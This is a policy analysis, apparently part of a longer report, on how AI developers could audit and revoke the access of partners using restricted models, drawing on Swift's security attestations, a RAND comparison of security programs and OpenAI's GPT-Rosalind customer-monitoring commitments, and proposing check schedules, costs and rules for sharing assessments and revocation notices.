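2. An independent assessor checks whether the customer meets at least the mandatory controls. The assessor can be an outside firm or a department such as internal audit, as long as it doesn't assess its own work.
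3. Between July and December, the customer attests to its compliance with each control. If it doesn't meet one, it gives a date by which it will. It must also name the firm or department that did the assessment.
4. Other institutions can see the result if the customer gives them access. They can use it to decide how far to trust the customer's payment messages.
5. Swift can report a customer to its financial supervisor for failing to attest, missing a mandatory control, skipping the independent assessment or connecting through a non-compliant service provider. Supervisors see these failures in a real-time application, according to Swift's *Submit KYC-Security Attestation*.

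New customers must attest before they can use the Swift network. If Swift doubts an attestation, it can require an assessment by an outside firm. Schellman's *A Guide to SWIFT Cybersecurity Assessments* notes that an assessment must also cover backup systems and the computers staff use to operate Swift.

Swift's *Perform an Independent Assessment* sensibly saves work by letting an assessor rely on the previous year's assessment once, if neither the customer's systems nor the controls have changed significantly. If the assessor relies on the 2025 assessment in 2026, the customer needs a full one in 2027.

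Swift reported that 89% of its customers had attested by the first deadline, in December 2017, and that they sent over 99% of the messages on its main service. At the end of 2023, 86% had a valid attestation, according to the National Bank of Belgium's *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2024), which leaves roughly 1,650 of about 11,800 users without one. Such customers send a small share of Swift's traffic, which is some reassurance for Swift. Low use would not reassure an AI developer in the same way, because a thief needs only one partner's account to reach the model, and may well choose a partner that rarely uses it.

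Swift told its overseers that no customer had reported a fraudulent message sent over its network since the start of 2021. This is the best reported result of the three programs, and the controls probably contributed to it. But it depends on customers reporting their own incidents, and banks had other reasons to improve their security after 2016. There is no comparison group to show how much of the improvement came from Swift's rules.

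The National Bank of Belgium, which leads the oversight of Swift, also found that supervisors used the attestations less than it had expected, partly because some countries have several supervisors and Swift had trouble identifying the right ones. Assessments varied in quality and ran over budget, so Swift began certifying assessors in 2023. About half the customers with an independent assessment had used their own staff to do it.

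| | Classified contractors | Pathogen laboratories | Swift customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a check | The yearly self-inspection, a change of owner or managers, a government review | Registration and renewal, a lead scientist's departure, a loss, a government inspection | First connection, the yearly deadline, a demand from Swift |
| Who checks | The company and DCSA | The laboratory, government inspectors and the FBI | An internal or outside assessor |
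| What they examine | Foreign ties, insider-threat program, handling of classified material | People, rooms, records and inventory | Systems and computers used for Swift |
| What failure can cost | A poor rating or loss of the clearance | A corrective plan, a halt to work or loss of registration | A report to the supervisor |

### RAND's comparison of seven programs

Mitch and colleagues at RAND compared seven US security programs to find lessons for AI developers' own security rules. The programs included facility clearances and the rules for payment cards, health records, nuclear plants and chemical plants, but not the Select Agent Program or Swift. The researchers concluded that a program needs four things: an overseer with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and consequences for failure. Programs that were weak in one of these had more security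 gaps.

Some overseers lacked authority. For years the US electricity industry ran a voluntary program for keeping the grid reliable, which some companies didn't fully follow. The industry body itself asked for stronger powers, and Congress granted them in 2005.

Other oversight programs have lacked staff. The US health department enforces privacy and security rules for more than a million health care organizations, but at one point it had only 60 investigators, or one for roughly every 17,000 organizations. The US government's approval program for cloud services fell so far behind that some agencies used services without approval. A long queue of renewals at an AI developer could cause a similar problem if partners shared one approved account while they waited for others to be renewed.

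Requirements also became outdated. The Department of Homeland Security didn't review its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade, and some plants found that it no longer applied to them. AI developers would have to revise their own requirements much more often.

RAND found that self-assessment alone was not enough to verify security. When the health department began auditing a sample of organizations, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. Defense Department audits in 2019 found contractors without multi-factor authentication, a weakness that the department's certification scheme, CMMC, was meant to fix. Some automated tools for scanning payment-card systems missed known flaws, so organizations with serious weaknesses received certificates.

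Overseers usually gave an organization a plan and a deadline for fixing the problem. They rarely used their harshest penalties, keeping fines and expulsion for serious or repeated violations. According to RAND, their main aim was to get organizations to follow the rules and fix problems promptly, rather than to punish them. This approach is reasonable for a late training record, but a developer that finds a stolen credential shouldn't wait for a plan before acting.

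RAND could not determine which program produced the best security because too little data on break-ins is public. Its evidence is mostly about whether organizations followed the rules. Compliance still matters to a developer, because a control provides no benefit once a partner stops using it.

### OpenAI's commitments for GPT-Rosalind

In the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 system card, OpenAI states that it has processes for monitoring customers after admitting them to its biology program. These are meant to detect signs of weapons work, malicious cyber activity, unauthorized access and use that doesn't fit the customer's approved purpose. OpenAI draws on automated classifiers, patterns across an account or organization, information from the customer and, where available, specialist review.

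OpenAI also "seeks to monitor" for unresolved security concerns, failures to maintain access controls, and material changes in the approved use, in how the customer deploys the model, or in who uses it. These are the right things to watch, because a vaccine laboratory that starts a different kind of virus research, or gives access to a new group of contractors, may no longer resemble the organization OpenAI approved.

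If OpenAI finds a problem, it can add monitoring, ask for information, restrict access, require the customer to fix its security or governance, or revoke access. But the system card sets no date for the next review and no deadline for fixing problems, and it gives OpenAI no right to audit the customer. OpenAI can see unusual prompts on its own servers, but it may learn about a new owner or a missing background check only if the customer reports it. With a fixed review date, OpenAI would at least have to ask about such changes.

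### A schedule for AI partners

How often a developer should check depends on how quickly a control can fail and how much harm the failure could do. Suppose 200 partners each have one serious lapse every two years, or 100 lapses a year in total. If the developer checks once a year, finds every lapse and gets it fixed at once, lapses last six months on average, and about 50 are open at any moment. With monthly checks, about four are open. With daily checks, usually none are open.

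Daily checks are practical only if software does them, and software can't test everything. The following schedule for partners that can prompt a restricted model therefore combines frequent automated checks with less frequent human ones.

| Check | How often | Who does it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and login settings | Daily | The developer's software | Unused accounts, weak logins, unfamiliar addresses |
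| Scan of internet-facing systems | Monthly | A scanning firm | Unpatched servers, exposed login pages |
| Log test | Every three months | The developer's reviewers | Missing records, work without approval, shared accounts |
| Unannounced exercise | Once a year | The developer or an outside tester | Slow response to a theft, an open test network |
| Renewal | Once a year, and after a major change | The developer, with an outside assessor for the most dangerous access | New owners, new staff, outdated attestations |

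**Account settings.** The developer can compare active accounts with the partner's list of approved users and disable any account unused for 30 days. The partner could also let the developer's software read settings directly from the partner's login provider, such as whether logging in still requires a security key. A dishonest partner would find this harder to fake than a screenshot.

Outside scans show what an attacker on the internet would see, and they require the partner's written permission. Given what RAND found about payment-card scanners, the developer should also test the scanning firm by having it scan a server where the developer has planted flaws. Even a good scan won't find an exploit on an isolated network or an employee's portable drive.

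In a **log test**, the developer picks requests at random from its own records and asks the partner to identify who sent each one, from which device, and for which approved job. The partner has two working days to answer. The test shows whether the partner keeps its own records and whether they match the developer's, without the developer having to read any prompts. If 5% of a partner's requests had no valid approval, a test of 20 requests would include at least one of them 64% of the time, and a test of 60 would include one 95% of the time, so the developer should ask about more requests where the access is most dangerous. A partner that invents approvals could pass unless the developer also confirms a few of them with the client or the manager who supposedly signed.

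The developer can run **unannounced exercises**, which the partner agrees to in advance without being told the date. In the simplest one, the developer phones the partner's security contact on a Saturday, names a credential to treat as stolen, and measures how long the partner takes to revoke it and find out who used it. In another, the developer checks whether a program inside the test network can reach an outside server. One person at the partner, outside the team being tested, should know about the exercise so that nobody reports it to the police as a real attack.

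The partners that pose the greatest risk may justify a full simulated attack. *The 2025 Financial and Market Infrastructures and Payment Services Report* (Goret and de Guzman, 2025) describes how central banks in Europe already work with ethical hackers who imitate real attackers' methods against financial firms. Such a test could show whether someone who breaks into an employee's laptop can reach the stored exploits, something few questionnaires would reveal. But it is expensive and can disrupt a partner's work, so a small firm with access only to finished findings shouldn't have to go through it.

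The developer can use the checks that take little effort to decide which partners to inspect in person. US nuclear regulators similarly direct inspections toward plants that report recurring or serious problems. But if partners with good indicators were never inspected, a partner could concentrate on the indicators and neglect the rest of its security. The developer should therefore also inspect some partners at random. If it inspects a random 10% of them each year, each partner has a 27% chance of being inspected at least once in three years.

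### Renewal and revocation

Approval should end after a year unless the developer renews it. Hurel and colleagues likewise recommend time-limited access for outside evaluators. An expiry date is safer than an open-ended approval with yearly reviews because access stops if everyone forgets the review. The developer has to start the renewal review early enough that honest partners don't lose protection because its staff are busy.

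At renewal, the partner should confirm every earlier answer and supply new evidence for any that could have changed. Swift's rule that an assessment can be reused only once would work well for low-risk partners. Partners with the most dangerous access should get a full assessment every year.

The developer should review a partner again immediately if it has a new owner, a new head of the red team, a new login system or a security incident, or if it moves to another country. Partners may not be free to disclose merger talks, particularly if the developer does business with a competing bidder. A workable rule is that the partner gives notice before the sale closes, and the developer pauses restricted access from the closing date until it has reviewed the buyer.

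The developer also needs to decide in advance how it will respond to each kind of failure. Otherwise it may treat a large customer more leniently than a small one.

| Finding | Response | How the partner regains full access |
|---|---|---|
| An outdated staff list or late report | A warning and 30 days to fix it | It sends the correction |
| A weak login or an open test network | Suspension of the affected users or workspace | It passes a new test |
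| A suspected theft, or refusal of an inspection | Suspension of all restricted access | An independent inquiry finds the cause and the partner fixes it |
| Deliberate misuse or a concealed incident | Revocation | It reapplies after at least a year, with an outside assessment |

Suspension should be quick and easy to reverse, because the developer will sometimes be wrong. Revocation can wait until the partner has seen the evidence and answered it, since a suspended partner can't use the model in the meantime.

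### What the checks would cost

The human checks would take about 37 hours per partner per year, assuming that each quarterly log test covers 20 requests at ten minutes each, the yearly exercise takes one working day, and the renewal takes two. For 200 partners, the developer would need four or five full-time employees.

Outside assessments cost more. The Defense Department expected a small contractor to pay a CMMC assessor roughly $31,000. At that price, yearly assessments of the 50 partners with the most dangerous access would cost about $1.6 million a year, which a leading AI company can afford.

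The same program for 100,000 partners would need about 2,200 reviewers, even without outside assessments. A developer that wants to help that many organizations can run only the automated checks on most of them. This is another reason to give most defenders finished findings, which need less supervision.

The partner's costs matter too. RAND reports that many small firms told researchers that security rules kept them out of defense contracting, partly because they had no security staff. The developer could pay for small partners' assessments, which would also let it choose the assessor.

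### Checking without the powers of a state

Unlike a government inspector, a developer can't access the FBI's files, enter a building against the owner's will or send anyone to prison. If a partner refuses an inspection, the developer can end its access but can't find out what the partner is hiding.

Because the developer runs the model, it can monitor a partner's use every day and cut off further use within seconds. DCSA staff, by contrast, see a contractor's work only during a review. The schedule should therefore rely mainly on the developer's control of its own servers and use visits to check what the developer can't see from there, such as how partners store exploits.

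Swift has no state powers, so it informs authorities that do. An AI developer could do something similar for partners that already have a regulator, reporting a bank's serious failures to its financial supervisor or a laboratory's to the Select Agent Program. The partner would have to agree to this in its contract. Supervisors made little use of Swift's data, so the developer should first ask the regulator whether it wants such reports and who will read them.

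Most penetration-testing firms have no such supervisor. Swift may report the failures of customers without a supervisor, such as ordinary companies, to the institutions they exchange messages with. The equivalent for a testing firm would be its clients, who trust it with access to their systems. A developer could publish a list of firms in good standing for clients to check before hiring one. This would put commercial pressure on careless firms, but it would also tell attackers which firms have access to powerful models. A private lookup service for clients would avoid most of that risk.

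Swift's own overseers long worked without binding powers too. The National Bank of Belgium and other central banks relied on persuasion until Belgium passed a law in 2025 giving the National Bank stronger powers over information and enforcement. Vincent Versluys of the National Bank, writing in Goret and de Guzman's article, attributes the change to Swift's new technology, its move into competitive services and a changing political and regulatory environment, and doesn't mention any failure of the old arrangement. Private rules can evidently work for a long time when both sides value the relationship, but they are least reliable for a partner that no longer cares about keeping its access.

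### Whether developers should share assessors

A testing firm that uses both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could have to answer two sets of questionnaires about the same laptops and have them scanned and inspected twice. If both developers accepted one assessment, the firm would save money and each developer could afford a more thorough check. RAND describes a similar arrangement for AI developers' own security, in which an industry body would certify companies after an outside audit and list them in a public registry. RAND expects such a body to have weaker requirements than a government program, because companies can choose not to join.

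The developers need to agree on what they are checking before they can share results. Hurel and colleagues recommend common names for levels of access and common security standards for evaluators. Anthropic's three tiers don't currently correspond neatly to OpenAI's Blue and Red, so an assessment adequate for one company's tier may be too weak for the other's.

When two developers share an assessor, its mistakes can also expose both of them, for example if it overlooks open networks at 50 partners. The developers could reduce this risk by approving several assessors, rotating them every few years and having a second firm repeat a small random sample of assessments. They should still do their own log tests and account checks, because only they have the records these require.

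### Whether developers should share revocation notices

Developers have strong reason to tell each other when they revoke a partner's access for stealing or selling dangerous outputs. Otherwise, the expelled firm can apply to another developer the same week with the same genuine certificates. A developer that learns a partner's login was stolen should also warn other developers quickly, because the thief may be inside the partner's network and able to reach its other AI accounts.

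But a false accusation would do far more damage if every developer acted on it. A small firm might lose all its restricted access, and then its clients, because one reviewer misread a legitimate test. Developers are also competitors, and an agreement among them to refuse the same customer could break competition law.

Swift lets each institution decide how to respond to another's attestation, and AI developers could treat revocations of access the same way. A developer that revoked a partner's access would send the others a notice giving the partner's name, the date, the general reason and whether the partner disputes it. Each recipient would then investigate and make its own decision. The partner would see the notice and could add a reply, unless telling it would interfere with a criminal investigation. If the developer that sent the notice reversed its decision, it would have to send a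 correction to every recipient.

Developers shouldn't notify each other when a partner loses access over a routine failure, such as a late renewal or a misconfigured login. Such notices would do little for other developers' security and would discourage partners from admitting mistakes. Developers could limit notices to suspected theft, deliberate misuse, concealed incidents and false answers, and delete them after a few years unless a new incident occurs.
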